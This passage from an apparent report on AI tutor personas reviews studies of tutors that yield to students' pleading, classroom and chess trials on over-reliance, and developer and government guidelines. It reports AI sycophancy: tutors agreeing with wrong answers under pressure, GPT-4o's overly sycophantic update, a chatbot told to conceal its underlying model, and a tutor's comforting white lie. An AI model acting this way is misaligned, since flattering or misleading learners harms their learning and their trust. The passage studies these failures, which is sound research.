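| Says that their notes agree with the claim | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Pleads not to hear that they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude each gave way about 14% of the time overall, but to different kinds of pressure. In physics, Maya's subject, GPT-5.2 gave way to pleading in 22 of 125 cases and Claude in 4 of 126.

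The true rates may be higher. The same two models also acted as judges, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 cases where the judges disagreed and ruled that the tutor had given way in 520. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the overall rate would be above 20%. But the researchers' standard may be strict, since correcting a learner kindly and giving way politely can look very similar.

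The study didn't score the tutor's first reply, so it can't show how many of these failures the pressure caused. It also varied only the student's behaviour. To test whether a warm persona makes a tutor give in to pressure more often, researchers would have to run the same exchanges with a warm tutor and a plain one.

### Correcting a discouraged pupil

Suppose Maya has got three problems wrong in a row. She tells Sam that the ball's acceleration is zero at the top of its flight because the ball has stopped. She adds that she feels stupid and begs Sam to say she is right this time.

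She is asking for both comfort and agreement, and only agreeing with her would be inaccurate. A sycophantic tutor comforts her and agrees, saying, "Don't be so hard on yourself! You're basically right, because the ball really does stop for an instant at the top." A blunt tutor just says, "Incorrect. It is 9.8 metres per second squared, downwards." This is accurate, but it doesn't address her discouragement and leaves her nothing to work out.

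Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in the human writing models learn from, warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction. This could lead a warm model to give the first reply. After "Don't be so hard on yourself!", more reassurance is a natural way to continue.

The sycophantic reply is also hard to catch, because the only thing wrong with it is the phrase "basically right". Kasneci and Kasneci quote an even subtler failure. A student who believed that cells need oxygen only for breathing, and not to get energy from food, said they were feeling dumb and asked the tutor to confirm the answer. GPT-5.2 apologised and agreed that "we need oxygen to breathe", which is true but doesn't correct the mistake about energy. Claude also apologised and called the confusion very common, but then corrected it. Both replies were warm, so warmth doesn't explain the difference.

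Sam could do the same for Maya: "Getting three wrong in a row is discouraging. You're right that the ball's velocity is zero at the top, but its acceleration isn't. If both were zero, what would the ball do next?"

The sympathy is about her afternoon and the praise is for something she got right, so neither suggests that her answer is correct. Sam tells her plainly in the second sentence that it isn't. Without that sentence, she could think Sam had accepted her answer and was asking her to explain it. The question then lets her work out for herself that the ball would hang in the air if her answer were right.

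This reply still doesn't give Maya what she asked for, and she may feel worse for a moment. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that correction can make some learners less willing to persist, and they did not test either kind of reply on real pupils. If Maya would give up after hearing that she was wrong again, Sam might do better to ask her what the ball does next before telling her whether she is right, as long as it tells her before she moves on.

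## Classroom trials, usage records and surveys

Over-reliance in classrooms mostly takes the form of a tutor doing too much of a pupil's work, which can happen even when the tutor never backs down on a fact. Several large trials have measured the harm this does, though none was designed to test a persona.

### A mathematics chatbot in Turkey

The 17% figure that Qadir and Mumtaz cite comes from the best-known trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). It tested two GPT-4 chatbots with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

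In each of the four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Only the practice differed between classes. Control classes had their notes and textbook. A second group had GPT Base, a plain chatbot instructed to help with the problem and do as the pupil asked. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

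| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam later in the same session, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% below the controls, or about five marks out of 100, while the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the controls.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines the reasons. Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and its reply was right only 51% of the time. Pupils scored 36 points above the controls on problems that it always got right, but about 9 points below them on problems where it always made a logical error. Arithmetic errors did as much damage as logical ones, although pupils should find them easier to catch. Many pupils evidently copied answers without reading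 them and so accepted wrong ones, as in the experiments with planted errors.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that the copying, rather than the misinformation, caused the loss on the exam. They found no significant link between the chatbot's logical errors on a practice problem and pupils' scores on the matching exam problem. But their estimates leave room for both causes. Combining the coefficients with the chatbot's average rates of logical errors (42%) and arithmetic errors (8%) gives:

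−0.035 − (0.42 × 0.029) − (0.08 × 0.099) ≈ −0.055

This nearly matches the overall loss of 0.054. The first term is the loss if the chatbot were never wrong. The other two terms come from the chatbot's errors and make up a little over a third of the total. The margins of error are wide, so the true share could be anything from none to most of the total.

The split matters because current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did. On these estimates, a chatbot that was always right would still have lowered pupils' scores by 3.5 marks, or about 11% of the control group's score. This smaller loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

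The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the controls, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

### A button that reveals the best move

Two of the same researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, ran a longer trial with Stefanos Poulidis of INSEAD, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They chose chess, where a computer's advice is nearly always better than a club player's own choice of move, so wrong advice was hardly a factor.

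Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger, who trained at home for 12 weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150. *Research platform overview*, Poulidis's page about the software, describes the design. Everyone played against an engine adjusted to their level. At critical moments, the program told players that a best move existed without revealing it. If they missed the move, the program showed and explained it afterwards. The only difference between the groups was that one, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

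Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, which one of the researchers wrote, requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. The button group also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using the button made success feel less like an achievement.

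Playing fewer games could explain a good part of the gap between the groups. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would cut a 64% gain to about 49%, a drop equal to nearly half the gap. Practice usually has diminishing returns, so the real share is probably smaller, and the rest would come from learning less in each game.

Unlike the Turkish pupils, these players knew that using the button was hurting their learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one of them told the researchers the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Glessmer adds that 40% of the button group would choose to have no tips in future training. Stronger players were harmed no less than weaker ones, though players who had spent more time on chess before the study were harmed less. The difference between the groups remained in tests weeks later.

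Both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. Those members may have been less keen to begin with, but the button seems to have reduced the benefit of the training without eliminating it.

### Free access in a Berlin laboratory

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected that restricting access to a tutor would help, but found the opposite. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook, then immediately gave them a 25-question test. One group had only the text, another could also use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and the third had to read for ten minutes before it could use the tutor.

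Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students with unrestricted access gained 0.34, while those who had to wait gained 0.13, which was not significantly better than having no tutor.

The evidence for the 0.21 gap between the two tutor groups is weaker than the evidence for the overall benefit, because the gap was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.066). The restricted group also had ten minutes less with the tutor, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of when students got help from the effect of how much they could get. However, students in that group sent slightly more messages (7.0 against 6.1), so the shorter time didn't leave them with fewer answers.

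Students with unrestricted access to the tutor still did their own reading. On average, they read for nearly six minutes before asking it anything, then asked more questions as they continued. The restricted students, who had to wait for the tutor, sent a burst of questions as soon as it became available. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the wait interrupted their studying by making them put off resolving their confusion.

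The restricted group was also the only one that enjoyed preparing significantly more than the students without a tutor did, so enjoyment was again a poor indicator of learning.

### Why the trials disagree

The most likely explanation is that the Berlin students had no exercises for the tutor to do. A student who asks what a paragraph about economics means is still studying it, whereas the learners in Turkey and in the chess clubs were practising on problems that the help could solve for them.

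The rewards differed too. In Turkey, practice scores counted towards pupils' final grades, so pupils could earn marks by copying right answers. The chess players were trying to win games and move up a leaderboard. In Berlin, students could earn money only on the tests and could not finish early, so they gained nothing by taking shortcuts while studying.

Time might also matter, since the chess players came to depend on the button over weeks, while the Berlin students had less than half an hour. But the Turkish pupils' losses appeared in exams taken straight after practice, so dependence can do harm without months of use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that a study's duration had no significant effect on how much students benefited.

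When students are tested could matter more than how long they use the tool. Dolan (2026) reports an experiment in which students who relied on AI to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later. Hardman, in *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates*, describes a 2026 study in which a conversation with an AI changed people's beliefs more than a textbook refutation did, but this advantage was gone two months later. The gains in Berlin might also fade, but Fischer and colleagues tested students only once, so they could not check.

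"Restricted" also meant something different in each trial. The Berlin students faced a ten-minute lock, the chess program controlled when help was available, and GPT Tutor was always available but withheld the solution. The results are fairly consistent with each other if the harm comes from help that replaces the exercise. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI-supported mentoring, a system that could not supply answers and asked students about their strategies seemed to support their self-regulation, which fits this explanation.

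In both the chess and Berlin trials, outcomes differed between types of learner. Motivated chess players lost less. In Berlin, the students who cared least about avoiding boredom gained 0.50 standard deviations from the tutor, while the others gained almost nothing. Fischer and colleagues call such comparisons only suggestive, because each uses only part of the sample.

If Sam's friendly persona made Maya keener on physics, she might use the tutor's help more sensibly. But the chess researchers measured motivation by the hours players already devoted to the game, and a cheerful tutor may not be able to create that kind of interest.

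### Dependence without a personality

These trials varied access and hints, so they show that learners can become dependent on AI help, but not that social cues cause this dependence. The chess players are the clearest case because they grew dependent on a button that had no name or face and never praised them.

The Turkish trial included one incidental social cue. GPT Tutor was instructed to be encouraging and to let pupils know that they could solve the problem, while GPT Base was not. GPT Tutor was also the one that did no measurable harm, but a much more plausible reason is that it had the solutions and refused to reveal them. It is still an example of a chatbot that combined encouragement with a refusal to do the work.

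A persona might still affect pupils' dependence by changing how easily the tutor gives in. In tests with simulated students, some models accepted a wrong answer when the student pleaded. A pupil could also plead to be told the correct answer, and a tutor trained to please might give it.

### What students ask for

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes usage records from Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy. Whenever a change makes Khanmigo less likely to give away answers, some students find new ways to get them, which undoes part of the improvement.

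Refusing to give answers also has drawbacks. One change made Khanmigo give away the final answer 85.5% less often, but "cognitive engagement", a measure of how actively students think instead of just requesting the answer, fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues think this happened because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. Hardman says Khanmigo's designers had earlier found that students gave up in frustration when it answered every question with another question.

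Older students behaved rather differently with a tutor that had no access to the solutions. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, analysed the 142,526 messages that 309 university students sent to an AI tutor during a 15-week cybersecurity course. The tutor was instructed to guide students with questions, and only 3.5% of messages asked outright for a solution.

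That is still about 5,000 requests, or 16 per student. Tompkins and colleagues call a conversation "reactive" if the student tends to start out confused and keeps submitting code and error messages, and "proactive" if the student asks focused questions. About 26% of reactive conversations included a direct request for the solution, compared with 12% of proactive ones. A student who pastes in one error message after another may also be letting the AI do the thinking without ever asking for the answer, so 3.5% probably underestimates dependence.

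Students completed more challenges when their conversations were proactive, and the gap grew from under 1% in the introductory material to 14.3% in the most advanced. Proactive conversations may partly reflect how well a student was already doing, because asking a focused question requires some understanding of the problem. The gap therefore doesn't establish that asking better questions helps.

Some students hardly use the tutor at all. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, a university field study from autumn 2023, ChatGPT replaced human study partners in half-hour sessions. Of the 216 students assigned to use it, 34 did not consult it on any quiz problem. Presenting the AI as a "learning peer" did not get every student to use it, but the study tested no other role for comparison.

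People may also seek feedback when it is pleasant instead of when it is useful. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert examined the records of 52,000 users of an online chess platform. Users were far more likely to look at the AI's feedback after a success than after a failure, even though their play got worse after feedback on successes and better after feedback on failures. A tutor that praises freely could strengthen this habit, but the chess records don't test that.

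### What students and teachers report

Surveys tend to link heavy use of AI with worse results. In the first of two surveys described by PsyPost, students who used generative AI more felt more helpless and had slightly lower grades. Conscientious students used it less, so conscientiousness, rather than AI, may explain some of the difference in grades. In the second, students who used AI "thoughtlessly" had less confidence in their own ability, and the link was stronger among women. The researchers asked all their questions at one time, so they cannot tell whether careless use lowers confidence or low confidence leads to careless use.

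The Turkish pupils' misjudgements are a reason to be cautious about any survey of this kind. If pupils can't tell an hour later that they have learned less, their opinions about the effects of a year with a chatbot are weak evidence. Surveys are better at recording how students feel about a tutor than how it has affected them.

Direct evidence from young children is especially scarce. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* interviewed middle-school and high-school students about trust, but relied on teachers' daily notes for elementary pupils to avoid burdening the children and disrupting lessons. Those notes may miss what a seven-year-old privately believes about a chatbot. The platforms hold far more data on children, but none of the measures that Udeshi and colleagues list for Khanmigo records whether pupils trust it or confide in it.

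### A hundred thousand YouTube comments

Qadir and Mumtaz looked through 104,984 YouTube comments for signs of how people relate to an AI teacher. Of these, 72,178 were about AI-generated philosophical debates and 32,806 were about engineering tutorials made by people. They also coded 300 comments by hand, 150 of each kind.

In the hand-coded sample, 47% of the comments on AI debates mentioned the AI as creator, while 20% of those on tutorials mentioned the human creator. Viewers thanked the human teachers in 21 comments and never thanked the AI. Most comments took no position on whether the content could be trusted (97% of those on AI debates and 91% of those on tutorials).

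The comments hardly support the claim in the paper's abstract of "strong anthropomorphic projection despite minimal cues". Some viewers joked about the AIs as if they had personalities, as when the chatbot Grok chose $500,000 in a moral dilemma. But a joke about a greedy chatbot is weak evidence that anyone believes it wants money, and the lack of thanks suggests that viewers did not treat the AI as a teacher.

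Even that conclusion is shaky, because the two sets of videos differ in subject as well as creator. People thank someone who explains electromagnetism before an exam, and they argue about debates on religion. Researchers would need to compare AI and human videos on the same topic to find out whether the AI made the difference.

Qadir and Mumtaz also classify 73% of the commenters on AI debates as "Emotional Broadcasters". A comment could get this label if it used three emotional expressions or was just long, so a long, calm argument about ethics would count as emotional. Qadir and Mumtaz acknowledge that no human checked the automatic sentiment ratings and that debates differ from tutoring. Since none of the viewers was asking a tutor for help, the comments can't show how much learners rely on one.

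### How companies describe their tutors

Learners and teachers may also form an impression of a tutor before they use it. In *Oak National Academy’s Aila, Education AI Companies and the Anthropomorphising of AI*, Clarke (2026) measured human-like language on the websites of Aila, a lesson-planning assistant funded by the British government, and four educational AI products from private providers.

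Clarke used AnthroScore, which hides the product's name in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" is more likely than "it" to fill the gap. A score of 0 means that a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of a human pronoun by about 2.7. Aila scored 1.74, three of the private products scored between 1.79 and 2.27, and Khanmigo scored 6.24, or odds of about 500 to 1 in favour of a human pronoun.

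These scores are too unreliable to rank the companies. Aila's score is the average of three sentences, and each of the others comes from a single sentence. Khanmigo's sentence called it an always-available coach, and a coach is usually a person. One provider scored 1.79 for "We created Coschool to empower educators", which barely presents the software as human. Clarke's reading of the websites does show that all the companies describe their software in terms of help and partnership.

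Clarke also asked 155 educators whether the words "helper" or "assistant" would make them more or less likely to try an educational AI. Of these, 103 said more likely, 15 said less likely, and 37 said the words would make no difference. The question was hypothetical and only about trying a product, so it didn't measure whether teachers would overestimate the product's accuracy. The answers still suggest that social cues could influence which tutor a class gets.

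### The search for a long trial of personas

No published trial seems to have given learners tutors with different personas for a whole term and compared what they learned. Existing long trials varied other things. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes a five-month programming course in which 1,047 high-school students in Taipei enrolled. The trial's two groups had the same chatbot and differed only in the order of their practice problems.

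In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) review the wider field and count persona among the features a designer can control. They also point out that a tutor's ability to keep to a style is not evidence that learners benefit from it. Only 34 of the 88 studies they examined in detail measured learners' performance or learning.

Khan Academy could probably run the missing trial, since it conducted more than 40 live experiments on Khanmigo in five months. The experiments it describes changed the model, the model's speed, its instructions or the information it had about the student. Khan Academy mainly measures whether a student who has had help gets the next problem right alone, which would detect the kind of dependence seen in Turkey.

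A trial of personas would need to assign a version to each student, though. Most of these experiments assign one to each conversation, which suits a test of a faster model, but Maya can't grow fond of Sam if she meets a different character every evening. The trial would also need to run longer than the usual week or two, because Khan Academy reports gains of about 3% on its main measure, with margins of error about as large.

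The other kind of over-reliance, believing the tutor's mistakes, would be even harder to detect. Researchers would first have to find Khanmigo's mistakes, and Khan Academy's automatic checker misses about 41% of the conversations that contain a mathematical error.

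## What the evidence implies for designing a tutor's persona

Companies are choosing personas for AI tutors now, without the long trial that would show which ones work. The existing evidence can still guide them if they keep track of where it comes from. In the table, "direct" means researchers studied the choice, or something close to it, with people who were learning. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from a different setting or a looser comparison. A dash means there is no useful evidence. Direct evidence can still be weak, because some of it rests on one small experiment.

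| Design choice | Motivation | Trust | Acceptance of wrong answers | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Higher in schoolchildren (direct) | No clear change (borrowed) | No clear change (borrowed) | Slightly better on average (direct) |
| Natural voice | – | Probably higher (direct) | – | Little or no change (direct) |
| Name and role | – | No clear change from a name (borrowed) | – | Perhaps better if two characters split the roles (direct) |
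| Warm wording | Probably higher (direct) | Mixed (borrowed) | Probably higher (borrowed) | Better with politeness, mixed with sociability (direct) |
| Claims to feel or care | Mixed (borrowed) | Little gain (borrowed) | – | – |
| Confident wording instead of hedging | – | Probably higher (borrowed) | Higher (direct) | Mixed (direct) |
| Warning that the tutor can be wrong | – | – | Weak or mixed effect (borrowed) | – |
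| Asking the learner to try first | Some learners get frustrated (direct) | – | Perhaps lower (borrowed) | Avoids the harm that ready answers do (direct) |
| Asking the learner to check | – | – | Probably lower (borrowed) | – |

### The choices one by one

A face is easier to justify in a tutor for children than in one for adults, because the best estimate of how much a face raises motivation comes from schoolchildren. A simple character that points at the relevant part of a diagram is probably enough. The reassuring result on wrong answers deserves little weight because it comes from a small experiment.

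A natural voice can raise learners' trust in a tutor, reliable or not, without improving their learning. The added trust is harmless if the tutor is nearly always right. Any tutor that speaks should at least be easy to understand.

Calling a financial adviser David barely changed how human it seemed, so a name alone probably matters little. A role can imply reliability, so a company that calls its tutor a "physics expert" should have test results to support the title. Having one character encourage the learner and another explain the material is a promising idea, but nobody has tried it with a tutor that makes mistakes.

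**Warm wording.** Polite suggestions seem to help people learn, but people also accepted more wrong trivia answers from a warm chatbot. Flattery is the part to remove. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which people found sycophantic answers about personal disputes more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. In an earlier experiment, users trusted a sycophantic ChatGPT less, perhaps because they could see that its answers were wrong. Learners who can't see a tutor's errors are closer to the people in the *Science* study, so flattery may increase their trust.

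**Claims to feel or care** are the easiest cues to give up, because many learners don't believe them and no experiment has shown that they help anyone learn. They may also imply support that the software can't provide. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* warns that toys running on generative AI can misread a child's emotions, leaving the child without comfort from either the toy or an adult. Toys for very young children differ greatly from a physics tutor, but the same could happen to an upset pupil working alone.

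A tutor should sound as sure as it has reason to be. *Digital anthropomorphism and the psychology of trust in generative AI tutors* (2025), an opinion article, describes a "confidence heuristic": students often rate feedback as more useful when it sounds confident, even if it is inaccurate. Matching a tutor's wording to its reliability is technically difficult because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, language models still can't express uncertainty reliably. One approach is to ask the model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. But GPT-5.1 repeated two of its wrong physics answers every time, so this method would have marked both as certain.

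A general warning that the tutor can make mistakes is easy to add but probably achieves little. A specific one, such as "This tutor often misreads diagrams", shows learners what to check, and research on chatbot advice gives some reason to prefer it. To write one, the company must first find out what its tutor gets wrong.

**Trying first** has the best support of any choice in the table, because the trials in Turkey and in chess clubs showed what happens when learners can get the solution on demand. A tutor need not require it at every step. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the argument that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters less because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. By that reasoning, a tutor could do Maya's long division for her but make her work out which forces act on the ball.

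The experiments with planted errors suggest that students catch more mistakes when their task is to look for them. The opinion article recommends occasional "reflection nudges" and an exercise in which students rewrite a friendly AI reply in purely technical terms to see how much of its authority came from its tone. Neither has been properly tested with AI tutors. Learners would probably start to ignore a nudge that appeared after every answer.

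### The case for a plain persona

People who favour a plain persona argue that software has no feelings or friendships, so cues that suggest otherwise are misleading. The evidence that such cues improve learning is fairly weak, so removing them should do little harm.

The second claim is roughly right for adults and less so for children. But removing the persona would leave much of the over-reliance in place, because people also over-rely on tools that don't have a friendly manner. The chess players became dependent on a button. In the automation research that Qadir and Mumtaz cite, people missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to flag and followed nearly all its wrong directions.

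A plain persona can also do harm if it makes learners doubt a good tutor. Suppose that a learner who rejects the tutor's answer works alone and is right with probability *s*. Rejecting a right answer then costs her 1 − *s* correct answers on average, and rejecting a wrong one gains her *s*. Extra suspicion therefore pays only if, for each additional right answer she rejects, she also rejects at least this many additional wrong ones:

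(1 − *s*) / *s*

The figure is 0.25 for a learner who solves 80% of problems alone and 1.5 for one who solves 40%. Reaching 1.5 is very hard with a tutor that gives 99 right answers for every wrong one.

Qadir and Mumtaz describe an expertise paradox in which novices rely on AI too much and experts rely on it too little. Novices are therefore the most likely to accept a tutor's mistakes, but they also lose the most by rejecting its correct answers. Helping novices check the tutor's answers is better than making them generally suspicious, because a learner who takes a doubt to a textbook or a teacher loses only a few minutes.

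The formula is based only on correct answers, but a learner who works alone may learn something even when she gets the problem wrong. This is a reason to have the tutor ask her to try the problem before it helps, whatever its persona.

### The case for a rich persona

A tutor can't teach learners who have stopped using it, so the argument for a rich persona is strongest for those who would otherwise give up. The opinion article suggests that pupils with mathematics anxiety may respond well to patient, non-judgemental feedback, and that shy pupils may find a friendly AI easier to talk to than a teacher or classmates.

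A hypothetical class shows how strong this argument could be. With a plain tutor, 70 of 100 pupils finish a unit and average 85% on the test, while the 30 who give up average 40%. The class average is 71.5%. If a rich persona lowers finishers' scores by two percentage points because they believe more of the tutor's mistakes, the class average still rises as long as at least four more pupils finish.

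Nobody has shown that a persona can keep pupils going when they are about to give up on physics. Experiments have instead measured how motivated children feel during mostly short lessons and how many messages adults send to a chatbot. A persona could also keep pupils talking to the tutor without getting them to do more physics.

The average also doesn't show whether the persona's effects are fair. In the invented class, 70 pupils lose two marks each so that four can gain 43. A school might accept that exchange, or avoid it by offering the rich persona only to pupils who seem likely to give up. It would then need to watch those pupils closely, since an anxious beginner may also be the least able to spot a mistake.

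If people return to an AI that flatters them, a company that judges its tutor by return visits will tend to make it more flattering. The number of problems pupils later solve without help would be a safer measure of success.

### The case for warmth with honest confidence

The compromise is a friendly tutor whose confidence matches its reliability. Sam would sympathise with Maya about a bad afternoon and still tell her her answer was wrong. It would sound sure about the acceleration of a ball and less sure about a diagram it could barely read. The opinion article takes roughly this view and also recommends visible sources and prompts to reflect, but it acknowledges that much of its argument still needs testing in classrooms.

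The evidence best supports a persona that is polite, which seems to help learning, but does not praise answers. This persona also avoids the main drawback of a plain one, because it gives learners no reason to doubt the tutor more when it is right.

The weakness of this approach is that the tutor must be able to detect when it is likely to be wrong. If Sam can't do this, it will be a warm tutor that sounds more confident than it should. Warmth can also make a tutor less accurate, as the tests of models trained to be warm showed, though a prompt that asks for directness about facts may reduce this effect.

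Until models can estimate their own errors better, a tutor's warmth could depend on its measured reliability. A mathematics tutor that works from supplied solutions and is almost never wrong can be friendly. In a subject where the same tutor gets one answer in five wrong, it should be plainer, show its sources and ask learners to check its answers. The company would have to measure errors in each subject, which it should do anyway.

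### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published guidelines for how their models should behave. Both companies want their models to be warm without flattering users or encouraging unhealthy dependence.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the test for acceptable dependence is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic treats people who want to improve their own abilities differently, and nearly everyone who uses a tutor should be in that group.

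The test is sensible, but learners often lack the information to apply it, as the Turkish pupils' misjudgements showed. A tutor could help by regularly giving learners a short quiz to complete without help and showing them the result.

Anthropic also lists flattery among the things that people recognise as corrosive. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at the company, said that telling a person something "hard to hear" can be a way of caring for them, as long as it isn't harsh. The reply that sympathises with Maya and corrects her fits this description.

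OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a more exact rule against sycophancy. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. OpenAI also rules out white lies meant to make someone feel better. Sam's remark about having once found the topic confusing is such a lie.

OpenAI ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking suits someone who wants a fact, but it suits a learner less well because a hint may teach her more than a confident right answer. A hedged wrong answer might also teach her more than no answer if it prompts her to check it. OpenAI partly allows for this by telling its models to assume that users' long-term goals include learning.

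OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model may adjust its tone to suit the conversation but should depart from truthfulness only on explicit instructions. This is close to the compromise between plain and rich personas. It assumes that a model can change its tone without changing its factual claims, which the warmth-training experiments give some reason to doubt.

Companies that build on OpenAI's models can give the models explicit instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and Fred complies by saying that it isn't sure. A tutoring company could presumably instruct Sam to say it was confused as a child, although OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its usage policies. A school therefore can't infer how a tutor will behave from its underlying model alone.

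OpenAI is stricter about teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. It quotes the head of the American Psychological Association, who wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them, so that they learn to review its answers critically.

OpenAI went further in August 2026 with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which says that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in under-18s or imply to them that it has feelings or consciousness. It also shouldn't call itself a friend, according to an OpenAI representative in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. These restrictions probably do little harm to learning, since claims to feel or care have no known educational benefit.

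ChatGPT for Teens also includes Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and takes pupils through a problem step by step. When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut through homework, a reminder suggests switching to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set hours when it is on by default. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have similar modes, called Guided Learning and Learning mode.

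The evidence supports the idea behind these modes, but they help only the people who use them. The chess players kept pressing a button they knew was bad for them. A default that a parent sets is therefore more promising than a suggestion that a pupil can dismiss. OpenAI reports promising gains in its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but the announcement gives no figures.

Models also don't always follow the rules written for them. OpenAI calls its document a target, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of such gaps, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic despite OpenAI's rule against sycophancy. Later models still gave in to simulated students about one time in seven.

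OpenAI has kept revising the rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how a model should handle false premises, which matters when a pupil's question rests on a misconception. It also adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth and emoji use. That respects their preferences, but learners don't always choose the manner that teaches them best.

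### What governments ask of tutors

England has some of the most detailed rules on a tutor's persona. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. Under these standards, products for learners should avoid statements such as "I think", as well as names, avatars and characters that give an impression of personhood. A tutor called Sam would not meet the standards because of its name. The standards allow an exception for role play with a time limit and a teaching purpose, such as practising a foreign language.

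This rule is the strictest form of the plain position. The department's stated aim is to prevent harm to learners' emotional and social development, including emotional dependence. Experiments on test scores can't show whether that aim justifies the rule, but they do suggest that the rule has a drawback, since on-screen characters seem to motivate schoolchildren.

The ban on "I think" is harder to defend, because first-person expressions of doubt made users of a medical search tool more accurate. The experiment didn't prove that impersonal ones work less well. But OpenAI recommends "I think" and "I'm not sure" for expressing doubt, and the ban removes one of the simplest ways for suppliers to avoid "unjustified confidence", as the department also tells them to do. Allowing first-person wording for expressions of doubt would fix the problem.

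The standards on thinking have better support. The department expects tutors to start with hints, ask for an attempt, and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. It also expects them to report how often learners hand their thinking over to the system, for example by clicking a button to reveal a solution, and the chess trial tested a button almost exactly like that.

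Designers could apply these rules too rigidly. The department says that a tutor should not give complete worked examples by default. Yet researchers on cognitive load have long found that beginners often learn more by studying worked examples than by solving the same problems unaided. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing what a pupil already knows. A first lesson on a new kind of problem would be another good case for an exception.

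The department also forbids flattery and gives "That's a brilliant idea" as part of an example. The evidence supports this rule, particularly where the praise is for a wrong answer. Under a related standard, a product that detects distress should use "non-validating" language and direct the learner to human help. Presumably this means the product should not endorse a pupil's belief that she is stupid, but a cautious supplier might also stop its tutor from saying that three wrong answers in a row are discouraging, which would be a loss.

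The standards cover a tutor's manner in detail but set no maximum rate of factual errors. Under them, a product should perform consistently as intended, and suppliers should back their claims with evidence. Whether a friendly manner helps learners depends on how often the tutor is right, so suppliers should have to publish how often their tutor is wrong in each subject and how often it misses a pupil's mistake.

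The standards could help fill the gaps in the table. Developers should publish a plan for testing how their product affects child development, with their hypotheses and outcome measures. If they also published the results, schools would soon have better evidence on personas than researchers have produced so far.

It is unclear how many products meet the new expectations, but Tim Davies, who links many of the changes to a consultation with students, suspects that many tools now in schools don't yet do so (*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, 2026). The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined examples of what the standards mean in practice, so suppliers evidently need more guidance.

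The department links its standards on filtering and privacy to particular laws, but names none for its standards on cognitive, emotional and social development. A relevant law in the European Union, the AI Act, requires companies to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that infer emotions in schools from biometric signs such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutor with a camera could not lawfully guess from Maya's face that she was frustrated, but it could respond if she typed that she was. UNICEF, in more general guidance on AI and children, asks governments and companies to protect children's safety and privacy and to explain AI systems in terms that children understand.

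### Three answers to "Are you sure?"

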